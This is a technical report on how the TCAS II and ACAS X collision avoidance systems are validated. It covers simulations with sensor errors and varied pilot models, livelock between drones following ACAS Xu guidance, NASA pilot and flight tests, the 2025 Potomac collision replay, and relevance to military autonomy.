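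Developers can also use proofs to change the design. Jeannin and colleagues discussed three options with the developers: penalizing advisories outside their safe regions when computing the table, adding such a penalty in flight, or replacing an unsafe advisory just before the pilot receives it. Any of these could make the system alert more often or more forcefully. The safe regions do not account for nuisance alerts, so developers would need to simulate ordinary traffic to measure this effect.

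## Simulations that add sensor errors and varied pilots

Large validation studies usually simulate each encounter once, with pilots who all react in the same way. In independent work, Stroeve and colleagues instead repeated each encounter many times, varying the sensor errors and pilot reactions in each run. They found that the usual method often underestimates the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), more so for ACAS Xa than for TCAS II. They also found that two drones whose pilots strictly follow ACAS Xu's guidance can fail to get past each other.

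### What conventional studies hold fixed

Most studies use a standard pilot model defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The simulated pilot responds to a first resolution advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds. The aircraft accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, or at 0.35 g if the advisory reverses or strengthens an earlier one.

To allow for crews who ignore advisories, analysts run the same encounters again with one crew that never responds. They then combine the two results. If crews respond with probability R,

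P(NMAC) = R × P(NMAC | both respond) + (1 − R) × P(NMAC | one ignores)

This formula leaves out encounters in which both crews ignore their advisories. It also leaves out pilots who respond late or weakly, or who follow only a later advisory.

Analysts add altimeter errors after the run. They take the vertical separation d at closest approach from a simulation without errors, then calculate the probability that the true separation was less than 100 feet:

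p = Φ((100 − d) / σ) − Φ((−100 − d) / σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the standard deviation of the two altimeters' combined error. At 12,000 feet, each altimeter's error has a standard deviation of about 54 feet, which gives a σ of 76 feet. A run that ends with 200 feet of vertical separation and a horizontal miss of less than 500 feet counts as 0.09 of an NMAC. With 400 feet of vertical separation, it counts as almost zero.

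The calculation assumes that altimeter errors do not affect how the aircraft fly. But the avoidance system uses the same inaccurate altitude readings, so an error can change its advice.

### Errors that change the advice

*Modeling and simulation of intrinsic uncertainties in validation of collision avoidance systems* (Stroeve, Blom and colleagues, 2020) describes CAVEAT, a simulator built for EUROCONTROL that includes this effect. It is agent-based, which means that each pilot, sensor and avoidance system is a separate component with its own random variation. Altitude, range and bearing measurements contain errors. Some errors stay constant throughout an encounter, while others change from one measurement to the next. Pilots differ in how quickly and how strongly they respond, and in whether they respond at all.

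An altitude error can change the first advisory or delay it by a second or two. The system then sends the other aircraft a coordination message that depends on this advisory, so the error affects both aircraft. Once the pilots respond, the aircraft are in different positions than in the error-free run, which can change the next advisory.

In one example, two aircraft with TCAS flew level toward each other at the same altitude. Without sensor errors, TCAS told the first to descend and the second to climb, and they passed 900 feet apart vertically. In 10,000 runs with sensor errors, TCAS told the first to climb about half the time, and the average separation fell to 783 feet.

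The effect can be much larger. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stroeve, 2023) describes an encounter in which only one crew follows TCAS and its aircraft is already descending at about 2,300 feet per minute. In one run, TCAS instructs this crew to level off and then climb, and the aircraft pass 1,380 feet apart vertically. In another, slightly different sensor errors cause TCAS to instruct the crew to keep descending, and the vertical separation is 53 feet. Of 20 runs of this encounter, 13 ended in an NMAC with TCAS and 5 with ACAS Xa. The post-run formula cannot reproduce this effect, because it would treat a separation of 1,380 feet as completely safe.

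### How far the usual estimates are off

For the main comparison, Stroeve generated four sets of 50,000 encounters that would end in an NMAC if nobody acted. In one set the aircraft fly straight, and in the others they turn, change their vertical rate, or do both. He simulated each encounter 20 times, for a total of a million runs per set for each combination of system and pilot type. A million runs took about three hours for TCAS and seven for Xa on a desktop computer, so computing time doesn't seriously limit this method.

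Both aircraft carried the same system, and the standard pilots always responded. The table shows the remaining NMACs per 1,000 encounters. Both methods include range and bearing errors but treat the constant altimeter error differently. The table omits the straight encounters because almost none ended in an NMAC.

| Encounters | System | Altimeter error during the run | Altimeter error added afterward | Difference |
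|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | TCAS II | 2.08 | 1.96 | −6% |
| Turns | ACAS Xa | 0.047 | 0.035 | −26% |
| Vertical changes | TCAS II | 1.80 | 1.70 | −6% |
| Vertical changes | ACAS Xa | 1.60 | 1.38 | −14% |
| Both | TCAS II | 3.93 | 3.60 | −8% |
| Both | ACAS Xa | 3.43 | 3.11 | −9% |

The usual method gives a lower estimate in every row, and the gap is always larger for Xa. The evidence for a general bias is fairly strong, but the evidence that the bias is worse for Xa is weaker. The 26% gap comes from only 47 NMACs in a million runs, so chance could explain it. When aircraft both turn and change their vertical rate, the gaps for the two systems are nearly equal. The systems differ most clearly in encounters with only vertical changes.

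In a second comparison, with altimeter errors alone, the gap for Xa in encounters with turns is 39%. The exact percentage means little because the conventional estimate is based on only about two NMACs in 50,000 runs.

Sensor errors also appear to affect Xa more. In encounters with vertical changes, they raised the NMAC probability by about 70% for TCAS and 120% for Xa, partly because Xa starts from a lower probability. The absolute increases are much closer, at 0.74 per 1,000 encounters for TCAS and 0.88 for Xa. Xa still had fewer NMACs than TCAS in these encounters, and in encounters with turns it prevented nearly all the NMACs that remained with TCAS.

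Stroeve also simulated encounters in which the aircraft would narrowly miss each other if nobody acted. In those with both turns and vertical changes, Xa induced 0.49 NMACs per 1,000 encounters and TCAS induced 0.34. This difference is smaller than Xa's advantage over TCAS of 0.50 per 1,000 in encounters headed for an NMAC. But Xa would have more NMACs overall if these narrow misses were more than about 3.4 times as common as encounters headed for an NMAC. It isn't possible to tell from Stroeve's encounters whether they are, because he drew speeds and miss distances evenly from fixed ranges instead of using an encounter model.

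### Pilots matter more than the choice of system

Stroeve then replaced the standard pilot with three others. The first always responds, but with varying speed and strength. The second varies in the same way and ignores 10% of first advisories, but usually follows a later one. The third, which Stroeve calls "stubborn", also ignores 10% of first advisories, and then ignores every later advisory in the same encounter. The table below shows the remaining NMACs per 1,000 encounters, with TCAS first and Xa second.

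| Encounters | Standard pilot | Varied response | May follow later advisory | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 1.2 / 1.4 | 11.1 / 10.3 |
| Turns | 2.1 / 0.05 | 2.3 / 0.28 | 3.9 / 3.1 | 13.4 / 11.9 |
| Vertical changes | 1.8 / 1.6 | 2.3 / 2.1 | 4.7 / 4.3 | 16.3 / 15.4 |
| Both | 3.9 / 3.4 | 4.6 / 4.9 | 7.6 / 9.5 | 19.5 / 21.1 |

In most rows, changing the pilot makes far more difference than changing the system. It can also reverse the ranking, as in the bottom row, where Xa is better with the standard pilot but TCAS is better with the other three. These complicated encounters are much rarer in real traffic than straight ones, so this result does not show that TCAS is safer overall.

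Much of the stubborn pilots' risk follows from the assumption that each crew independently ignores its advisories 10% of the time. Both crews then do so in 1% of encounters, which guarantees at least 10 NMACs per 1,000. The conventional formula omits this case. With R = 0.9, it gives 6.9 NMACs per 1,000 for TCAS in the bottom row, compared with 19.5 in Stroeve's simulation. About four fifths of the gap comes from encounters in which both crews ignore their advisories. Analysts could address this part of the criticism without new simulations by adding these encounters to the conventional formula.

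Slow responses are harder to add afterward. In Stroeve's example with ACAS Xa, the aircraft pass 659 feet apart vertically if both pilots respond normally, and 450 feet apart if the second pilot does nothing. When the second pilot responds late, Xa reverses its advice just as that aircraft begins to follow the first advisory, and the encounter ends in an NMAC.

### A pilot model learned from recorded advisories

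Lincoln Laboratory, which helped develop ACAS X, has also found that simple pilot models can underestimate risk. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) used 80,955 recordings of TCAS encounters from radars around large American airports. Londner and Moss included only encounters in which the first advisory was to climb or descend, and counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

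By this measure, pilots responded 56% of the time, or 62% when the team left out approaches to parallel runways. A search program picked out five features that best predicted the response:

- whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent
- whether the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or to descend
- the horizontal distance to the intruder
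- the aircraft's vertical rate

The response rate was about 4% for climb advisories that interrupted a descent to a parallel runway when the intruder was less than a mile away. It was nearly 100% for descend advisories in the same situation, but those aircraft were already descending fast enough to count as responding.

Londner and Moss then simulated about four million encounters from the American correlated model. They compared their pilot model with one in which every pilot had a 66% chance of responding, which was the average for the simulated encounters. The risk ratio was 21% higher with their model when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when only one did.

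The average response rate was the same in both cases, so the difference came from which advisories pilots ignored. In the new model, they were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would help most. Suppose a response prevents 80% of NMACs in one kind of encounter and 20% in another, and both kinds carry the same risk. If pilots respond 66% of the time in each, they prevent 33% of all NMACs. If they respond 50% of the time in the first kind and 82% in the second, the average is still 66%, but they prevent only 28%.

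The increases of 21% and 11% may be too high. Few of the recorded encounters were dangerous, and many pilots who ignored an advisory probably had the other aircraft in sight. The model applies their low response rates to simulated aircraft on course for a collision. Londner and Moss acknowledge this mismatch. The recordings also come from crewed aircraft, so they provide little information about remote pilots.

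### Two drones that cannot pass each other

ACAS Xu's guidance for remaining well clear shows the remote pilot which headings and vertical rates to avoid. Unlike resolution advisories, this guidance is not coordinated between the two aircraft. It also contains no advice on how to return to the planned route.

Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean (2024), in *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems*, simulated pilots who follow this guidance strictly. When the current heading or vertical rate becomes unsafe, the pilot changes to the nearest safe one, then turns back toward the original course as soon as the guidance permits. Turning back can recreate the conflict and force the pilot to turn away again. If this continues, it is called a livelock, a computer science term for processes that keep reacting to each other without finishing their tasks.

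In one encounter, both drones fly at 120 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, one climbing and the other descending. If the pilots take 14.5 seconds to respond to most changes in the guidance, the drones weave but eventually pass. If they take only 4.5 seconds, the drones are still weaving when the simulation ends, five minutes after they should have passed. By then the two have flown almost 9 nautical miles farther than planned, and the guidance has changed about every four seconds. The drones stay well clear of each other throughout, so a count of NMACs or losses of well clear would not include this failure.

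Adding sensor errors ended the livelock in seven of ten further runs, probably because the errors made the two drones' movements less symmetrical. A simulation without sensor errors can therefore also make a system look worse than it is.

The full test had 72 encounters, all on course for a collision, with 15 combinations of pilot delays and responses. The team ran each encounter once without sensor errors and ten times with them. When pilots responded quickly and used both turns and vertical maneuvers, 14.6% of flights without sensor errors and 6.5% of flights with them still had guidance or an advisory more than two minutes after the planned meeting. The figure was zero when pilots used only vertical maneuvers.

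The rate of losses of well clear varied even more, from about 1% when pilots responded quickly in both dimensions to 28% when they only turned and first had to consult a controller. When pilots ignored the guidance and waited for a resolution advisory, the rate was at least 69%. In one combination with sensor errors, where pilots followed both the guidance and the advisories but only turned, at least one of the 720 runs ended in an NMAC.

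Stroeve and colleagues do not expect human pilots to weave back and forth like this for minutes. The simulated pilots ignored right-of-way rules, under which only one of two converging aircraft at the same altitude must give way, and no controller intervened. But these rules would not prevent every livelock. Stroeve found one in which only one drone maneuvered, and the rules do not apply to many encounters between climbing and descending aircraft. The problem would be more serious if an autopilot followed the guidance.

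One solution is to give the system the planned routes. Stroeve and Kroon tested a system that does this with A*, a standard method for finding a short path, and compared it with Xu. The livelocks also led Bahari Kordabad and colleagues to develop a route-based method.

### Tuning and testing on the same assumptions

Because ACAS X's designers tuned its penalties in simulation, a mistaken assumption in those simulations could produce a system that performs well only when the assumption holds. A final test with the same assumption would not reveal the problem, even with millions of new encounters. Stroeve compares the situation to machine learning, where developers test a model on data they did not use to train it. In his view, a test for approval needs different models of pilots and sensors as well as different encounters.

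The larger gaps for Xa could be a sign of this problem, since its tracking software is more advanced than TCAS's and might be expected to handle sensor errors better. Stroeve suggests that the designers may have tuned Xa with simulations that left out some errors or added them afterward, whereas TCAS's broader rules fit those simulations less closely. Testing this explanation would require tuning Xa again with all the errors included, which outsiders cannot do because the decision model and penalties are unpublished.

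The designers did consider uncertainty, which counts against the strongest version of this criticism. The logic evaluates several possible positions for each aircraft, and Stroeve, Blom and colleagues cite design studies that varied range errors, bearing errors and pilot delays. Lincoln Laboratory also developed a model of how remote pilots choose maneuvers, which Guendel, Kuffner and Maki (2017) describe in *A Model of Unmanned Aircraft Pilot Detect and Avoid Maneuver Decisions*. However, the model was built for DAIDALUS and leaves out the return to course, the step that produces the livelocks.

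French and European organizations outside the design team have also run development versions of ACAS Xa through 100,000 to a million encounters in their own simulators. EUROCONTROL's 2022 validation, based on European traffic, also found Xa safer than TCAS overall. These tests make it unlikely that Xa's advantage depends on one model of American traffic. Their treatment of errors is less independent, because EUROCONTROL's validation also added altimeter errors after the simulation had run.

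The stress tests that adaptively searched for failures in ACAS Xa also left out sensor errors and pilots who did not follow the system's advisories. The deliberately difficult encounters for ACAS Xu were not a fully independent test, because engineers used an early round of them to tune the system.

For Xa, the bias is probably too small to reverse the main result. If the usual method underestimates NMACs by 6% for TCAS and 14% for Xa, as it did in Stroeve's encounters with vertical changes, a measured safety gain of 20% would shrink to about 13%. This estimate is rough because Stroeve used artificial encounters at one altitude and a development version of Xa without position broadcasts. He draws no final conclusion about which system is better.

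The criticism is harder to answer for Xu because its pilots have to interpret guidance, sometimes consult a controller and decide when to return to course, so the results depend more on how a simulation models them. According to Stroeve and colleagues, Xu's developers reported in 2019 that about 10% of a large set of simulated encounters ended in a loss of well clear, but did not describe their model of the remote pilot. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the 10% comes from Xu and how much from the simulated pilots.

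## Pilots in simulators, flight tests and records from service

In June 2019, NASA checked the assumptions about remote pilots by having real pilots fly a simulated drone with ACAS Xu, as Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020) report in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*. In 97% of cases, the pilots responded to a first resolution advisory within five seconds, the delay that most simulations assume. They responded this quickly because the control station had already entered the maneuver for them.

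### Sixteen pilots at a control station

Sixteen active-duty drone pilots each flew four sessions of about 45 minutes. They flew a simulated MQ-9, a large military drone, at a cruising speed of 160 knots. Retired controllers helped run the simulated airspace, and the pilots also had to answer chat messages and deal with equipment failures.

Each session had six scripted conflicts. Four began with a corrective alert, after which the pilot was supposed to agree on a new course with the controller before maneuvering. The other two began with a resolution advisory, because the intruder either appeared late on radar or suddenly climbed or descended toward the drone. Two of the six intruders did not broadcast their position, so only the drone's radar could detect them, at up to 6.7 nautical miles.

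In an earlier test, pilots had to enter the advised heading or vertical speed themselves. They took an average of 4.5 seconds to respond to a vertical advisory, 7.4 seconds for a turn advisory and 9.1 seconds when Xu issued both at once. NASA then had the control station fill in the values, so the pilot only had to click "Send". In the main study, pilots responded to a first advisory in 2.9 seconds on average and to later advisories in 2.7 seconds. They met the stricter 2.5-second target for later advisories 70% of the time.

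The five-second delay is therefore realistic for this control station, but not for one where the pilot must enter a turn by hand. At a closing speed of 300 knots, the aircraft get about 1,200 feet closer before the turn begins if the pilot responds after 7.4 seconds instead of 5. A manufacturer whose station lacks automatic entry would need to repeat the simulations with a longer delay.

After a corrective alert, pilots took about 17 seconds to maneuver, almost exactly as long as in a 2016 NASA study that used DAIDALUS. This was too slow for many intruders that only the radar could detect. Corrective alerts for these intruders lasted 16 seconds on average, and in 37 of 65 cases Xu issued a resolution advisory before the pilot maneuvered. The table below shows how often the encounters led to a loss of well clear.

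| First alert | Xu, intruder broadcasts position | Xu, radar only | DAIDALUS, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective | 5% | 35% | 1% |
| Resolution advisory (a warning in 2016) | 6% | 39% | 38% |

The last column does not compare the two algorithms fairly, because the 2016 study had a longer radar range of 8 nautical miles and no sensor errors, while in the Xu study every radar-only encounter that began with a corrective alert was head-on. The losses of well clear with Xu were also shallow, averaging between 1% and 5% on a scale from 0 to 100% for how deeply the intruder entered the protected volume.

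The display caused six of the nine losses of well clear in the upper left cell of the table. Xu calculates which vertical speeds are safe, but this control station accepted only altitudes, so NASA converted the speeds into altitudes with a simple formula. The formula did not account for the drone's climb rate of 1,000 feet per minute. When only a faster climb would have been safe, the display could show a higher altitude as safe even though the drone could not reach it in time. A simulation of Xu's logic without a control station would not have revealed this fault. The other three losses followed an ineffective maneuver, a long wait on a busy radio frequency and a pilot's returning to course too early.

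### Headings that kept changing

Xu issued resolution advisories in 207 encounters, and in two thirds of these it advised only turns. In early tests the advised heading could change every second, so NASA limited the display to one change every five seconds. Pilots still received four or five headings per encounter. They complied with 94% of vertical advisories and 88 to 98% of initial headings, but only 51% of later headings, often because they were already turning in the right direction. A simulated pilot who follows every new heading is therefore unrealistic, although ignoring a small revision may do little harm.

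The next version of Xu, 5.1, had a similar limit and also waited to revise a heading until the drone had turned to within 23 degrees of it. A NASA researcher tried this version in 12 encounters with resolution advisories. The first revision now came after about 11 seconds instead of 5, and the number of headings fell to three or four. Later revisions still came four or five seconds apart. Xu also kept marking altitudes as unsafe for an average of 20 seconds after it stopped marking headings. The change worked as intended in these trials, but how other pilots would respond to it was not tested.

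Smith, Rorie and colleagues also report the sixteen pilots' opinions in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*. Most (88%) preferred to have traffic and flight controls on one screen, although the arrangement had no effect on their performance. They rated the stability of resolution advisories 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for corrective alerts. Letting the drone carry out advisories automatically would remove the pilot's delay, but the pilots were skeptical of it and rated it 2.5, because they wanted to be able to prevent an undesirable maneuver.

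The pilots encountered a scripted conflict every seven or eight minutes, so they had good reason to expect the next one. In Lincoln Laboratory's recordings of real TCAS advisories, airline and other pilots responded only 56% of the time. The NASA study is therefore better evidence of how quickly remote pilots can respond than of how often they would respond after months of uneventful flying.

### Flight tests on large drones

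Xu first flew in November 2014. *General Atomics Announces Key Developments in Sense and Avoid Technology* (Rees, 2014) describes the flight as a proof of concept by the drone manufacturer General Atomics, the FAA and Honeywell. NASA's record of the campaign, *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (Marston and Baca, 2015), places the flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California in November and December. The main test aircraft was Ikhana, NASA's civilian version of the Predator B. According to Design World, the encounters involved two remotely piloted aircraft and various crewed ones. The team completed 170 encounters in nine flights and collected more than 50 hours of data. Using two drones let the team test how Xu works when both aircraft carry it.

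NASA (2018) lists further detect-and-avoid flights in 2015, 2016 and 2017, and says they prepared the team for a flight in June 2018, when Ikhana used detect-and-avoid equipment to fly among other traffic without a chase plane. This was a milestone for drone operations, but a single flight provides almost no information about collision risk.

The tests between June and August 2017 included 250 scripted encounters. Davies and Wu used seven of them to compare Xu with DAIDALUS. In these seven, Ikhana was paired with a small crewed aircraft that carried both ACAS Xa and TCAS II. Ikhana's pilot followed Xu's guidance after a set delay in six of the seven. In those six, Xu gave only headings because it treated the drone as unable to climb or descend.

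In the seventh, the pilot deliberately ignored the advice and flew straight on. The aircraft approached each other head-on, with the intruder offset 0.6 nautical miles to the left. Xu advised a left turn of about 20 degrees, which would have taken the drone toward the intruder's side. Xu was marking this heading as unsafe, while headings to the right were free. It then increased the advised turn to 42 degrees, and about 40 seconds after its first advice it switched to advising a right turn of 48 degrees. DAIDALUS recommended only right turns.

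Davies and Wu suggest that Xu initially rated left and right turns almost equally, then favored strengthening the turn over reversing it until a left turn was no longer feasible. This would be consistent with ACAS X's penalties for reversals. Obeying the first advisory would have changed the encounter, so the test does not show that Xu's advice would have led to a collision. But Xu's advised heading contradicted its own display, which was a fault in either case.

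The recordings also exposed a weakness in DAIDALUS, which repeatedly dropped and restored its alert in the six other encounters, where the drone was 300 feet above the intruder. DAIDALUS projects the intruder's path in a straight line from its current vertical speed, and small errors in the reported altitude made the intruder appear to descend. With a vertical limit of 450 feet, an apparent descent of 150 feet per minute is enough to make the intruder seem safe one minute ahead. The problem disappeared when Davies and Wu used more precise satellite-navigation data. Xu, which considers several possible states of the intruder, kept its alerts on throughout.

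Xu issued collision avoidance alerts in all three encounters that used one of its two settings for well-clear guidance, but in none of the three that used the other. The settings were supposed to change only the earlier well-clear alerts. The pilots may have flown the two groups of encounters slightly differently, and with only three encounters in each group, Davies and Wu could not tell whether the settings or the flying caused the difference.

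### What a few hundred encounters can measure

The team that developed ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests, according to Katz and colleagues. This is far too few to measure the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC). In the American correlated model, about 3.1 encounters in 1,000 end in an NMAC when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. If the 279 had been ordinary encounters from that model, the probability of completing them all without an NMAC would have been

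(1 − 0.0031)²⁷⁹ = 0.42

even with no system on board. A perfect record would therefore barely distinguish a good system from none at all.

If n random encounters produce no NMAC, the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of an NMAC is about 3/n, or 1.1% for 279 encounters. When both crews follow TCAS, the simulated probability is about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. Showing through flight tests alone that a new system is at least this good would take about 61,000 random encounters without an NMAC. Scripted flights are even less informative about this probability, because the planners choose the encounters and keep the aircraft safely apart.

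Common faults are much easier to find than rare ones. A fault that affects 1% of encounters has a 94% chance of appearing at least once in 279 flights, but a fault that affects 0.1% has only a 24% chance.

Flight tests can also measure averages well enough to correct a simulator. Suppose alert times have a standard deviation of about 2 seconds across flights. Thirty flights then give the average with a standard error of 2/√30, or about 0.4 seconds. Engineers can run the recorded flight paths through the simulator and compare the alert times. If the simulated alerts come two seconds too early, the cause may be a sensor model with errors that are too small. Correcting that model improves the estimate for millions of simulated encounters, which are too many to fly.

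The Xa team used its flights in this way, and also found several performance problems. Xa then flew across the United States in ordinary traffic during a nine-month operational evaluation, which led to changes in the traffic advisories and the tracking software. Such a trial shows which alerts pilots would receive in unscripted encounters, including some that test planners might not think of. Katz and colleagues describe operational evaluations of TCAS and Xa but mention none of Xu.

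### What TCAS records revealed

A US monitoring program matches the messages that TCAS broadcasts about its advisories with tracking data on nearby aircraft, so analysts can see what led to an advisory and whether the aircraft were in danger.

The program showed that many advisories, such as those at the normal 500-foot separation, came from a mismatch between TCAS and normal procedures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes another mismatch in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the 2025 collision over Washington. An aircraft may climb quickly toward an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below other traffic. If it is 1,500 feet below the other aircraft and climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, it would reach the same altitude in 30 seconds at that rate. TCAS has no information that the pilot is about to level off, so it may issue an advisory.

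ACAS X itself has few service records. As of January 2026, no airline was operating ACAS Xa, according to the NTSB. European regulators had recognized its standard only in March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus had been unwilling to install a system they could not certify for use in Europe.

The records also have a gap close to the ground, because TCAS issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet when descending or below 1,100 feet when climbing. Encounters below these heights therefore produce no advisory messages for analysts to collect. An early trial in the 1980s led the designers of TCAS to raise its altitude limits. One reason for such limits was that aircraft waiting on the ground to take off triggered advisories in aircraft coming in to land. Modern transponders can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which would remove many of these false alarms, but the limits did not change.

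Recorded aircraft positions can fill this gap. After the Washington collision, the FAA used them to map encounters since January 2018 between airplanes and helicopters at 500 to 1,000 feet near the airport. The NTSB lists the lack of proactive data sharing and safety analysis among the safety issues in the accident.

### The last 19 seconds over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet on approach to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The jet carried TCAS II, and the helicopter had no collision avoidance system. Nineteen seconds before the collision, TCAS gave the jet's crew a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"), which pilots are trained not to maneuver on. The jet was already too low for TCAS to then issue a resolution advisory.

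Below this limit, the crews depended on the controller and their own eyes. According to FAA guidance, a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognize the danger, decide what to do and get the aircraft to respond. In that time, two aircraft closing at 300 knots get about a nautical mile closer. An aircraft on a collision course is hard to see early enough because it hardly moves in the pilot's field of view.

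The NTSB quotes a 1991 Australian review of field trials, which found that pilots without a traffic alert were generally unlikely to see a threatening aircraft until shortly before impact. Alerts made their search eight times as effective. The Washington crews also had to search at night over a brightly lit city, unlike the pilots in ASSURE's tests over rural Mississippi.

Investigators also had two airline crews fly the jet's approach in a simulator, with a traffic advisory at about the same point as in the accident. One captain looked ahead and saw only the river. The other captain's airplane got too high while he was searching for traffic, so he abandoned the landing. His crew rated its workload at 7 on a 10-point scale, meaning it was not tolerable. Two crews are too few to estimate a success rate, but their experience shows why a warning without a location or an instruction may be of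 little use during a demanding approach.

### Replaying the collision with other systems

For the NTSB, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated the accident with different collision avoidance systems and altitude limits. It used radar data, which gave a position every 4.7 seconds, and a more accurate reconstruction with one position per second. It ran each configuration at least 100 times with different sensor errors. The simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories but followed every resolution advisory, the first after five seconds and later ones after three.

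Replacing TCAS with today's ACAS Xa would not have produced a resolution advisory, because Xa has the same altitude limits. According to Wagner's (2026) presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Xa would have issued its traffic advisory eight seconds earlier. Lowering the limit so that TCAS could issue resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the probability of an NMAC by more than 65%. With Xa and the same lower limit, the probability fell by more than 90%.

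The laboratory also put a draft version of ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft system, on the helicopter and left the jet's TCAS unchanged. This reduced the probability of an NMAC by more than 50%. In some runs Xr could not alert because the draft stops issuing alerts below 200 feet, and the helicopter was flying close to that height. It was about 260 feet above the ground 48 seconds before the collision. Lincoln Laboratory expects a significantly larger benefit if the limit is lowered to 100 feet. NASA has flown Xr in 33 test encounters over Long Island Sound, and its alerts were largely effective. The final altitude limit for Xr was still undecided when the NTSB published its report.

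These percentages come from repeated runs of one encounter in which only the sensor errors varied, so they are not risk ratios for low-altitude traffic. They also assume that pilots always obey. If pilots responded only 56% of the time, as in the recorded TCAS encounters, the 90% reduction would shrink to about 50%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because few of the recorded encounters were as dangerous as this one, while a crew just above the ground has less room to maneuver.

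The NTSB calculated that a traffic display using position broadcasts could also have helped, by alerting the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and giving the helicopter's direction and distance. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position, so the display would have depended on ground stations relaying it from radar. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have produced an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but their helmets could not receive the sound, and Army pilots told investigators that they did not watch the tablets when flying low on these routes.

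The reconstruction is good evidence that the altitude limits mattered in this accident. It does not show what they should be, because lower limits might cause unnecessary advisories during thousands of normal landings. Answering that question requires simulations of ordinary airport traffic, including aircraft on the ground, and of pilots maneuvering at very low altitude. The same question arises for ACAS Xu's default limit of 1,000 feet. Wagner's presentation proposed two recommendations to the FAA on lowering Xa's limits, and one each to the FAA and RTCA on Xr.

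## Whether the method carries over to military autonomous systems

The method used to validate ACAS Xu suits a military drone that crosses civil airspace, because the drone meets the same traffic as any other aircraft. The method is much less suitable for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because an enemy may change tactics after learning how the weapon works, and people may disagree about which of its decisions were failures.

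### Military drones in the history of ACAS Xu

In October 2003, before ACAS Xu existed, the US Air Force asked MIT Lincoln Laboratory to study whether Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, could safely use TCAS. *Modifications to ACAS Safety Study Methods for Remotely Piloted Vehicles (RPVs)* (Kuchar, 2004) explains that Global Hawk can fly itself from engine start to shutdown, although a remote operator can intervene. It climbs steeply at low speed, then cruises at about 65,000 feet, where it may stay for more than 24 hours.

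Because radar had recorded too few Global Hawk flights near other aircraft, Kuchar proposed combining the existing models of crewed traffic with assumptions about how the drone would fly. Let A be the drone's vertical profile, such as a climb, and B the other aircraft's profile. Then

P(A and B) = P(B | A) × P_GH(A)

where P_GH(A) is the assumed probability that Global Hawk flies profile A, and P(B | A) comes from encounters between crewed aircraft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of those encounters include a climbing aircraft and 12% pair a climbing aircraft with a level one. P(B | A) is then 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%. If Global Hawk is climbing in 40% of its encounters, 16% of them pair a climbing Global Hawk with a level aircraft.

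*Update on the Analysis of ACAS Performance on Global Hawk* (Kuchar, 2006) assumed that the drone was in a steady climb in 40% of simulated encounters, in a steady descent in 40% and level in only 14%, because it cruises above most other traffic. Kuchar ran 200,000 encounters in each altitude layer with the European model and 310,000 with an older international one. Limits on how quickly Global Hawk can raise its nose had a small effect, increasing the risk ratio from about 0.040 to 0.055 in the lowest layer of the international model.

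TCAS clearly reduced the risk if the drone responded within 10 seconds, but Kuchar did not recommend installing it, because the simulations left out important parts of the problem. They assumed that no equipment failed. Nobody knew how often the radio link would delay a response beyond 10 seconds, and the drone had no pilot on board to look for the other aircraft.

The Navy had to solve a similar problem for Triton, its maritime version of Global Hawk. *Integration of Unmanned Aircraft Systems into Complex Airspace Environments* (Lutz, Frederick and colleagues, 2017) reports that no civil or military standard existed for the equipment, so the program had to work out its own route to certification. The program planned to meet a target collision rate per flight hour and to write a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence.

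Makers of military drones later helped test ACAS Xu itself. AIN's *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft* describes flights in 2016 with General Atomics' Predator B and Northrop Grumman's Firebird, which can fly with or without a pilot. Both flew scripted encounters against crewed aircraft, and the designers used the data to improve the algorithm. The president of the company that supplied the computer reported some errors in unusual cases but said the results had exceeded his expectations.

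These flights do not show that armed forces use ACAS Xu routinely. GA-ASI, the General Atomics company that builds the MQ-9, has an undated page titled *Detect and Avoid System* about the equipment it was certifying for the newer MQ-9B. That equipment uses TCAS II for collision avoidance, and the company lists an ACAS Xu version only as a plan.

### Who cites ACAS X as a precedent

Few publications claim that ACAS X is a precedent for military autonomy. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, make the clearest proposal for reusing its lessons. They suggest applying them to ships, ground vehicles and spacecraft, and consider the approval of ACAS X a useful case study for certifying other advanced decision-making systems. They do not extend the argument to weapons, and they expect systems that use machine learning to need new approval processes.

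The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends many of the methods used to validate ACAS Xu, including extensive simulation, adversarial testing and numerical estimates of risk. It also has sections on formal verification, automated searches for unusual results, and testing after a system enters service. Its executive summary does not mention ACAS X, and engineers in many fields use these methods, so the overlap is not evidence that the department took them from aviation.

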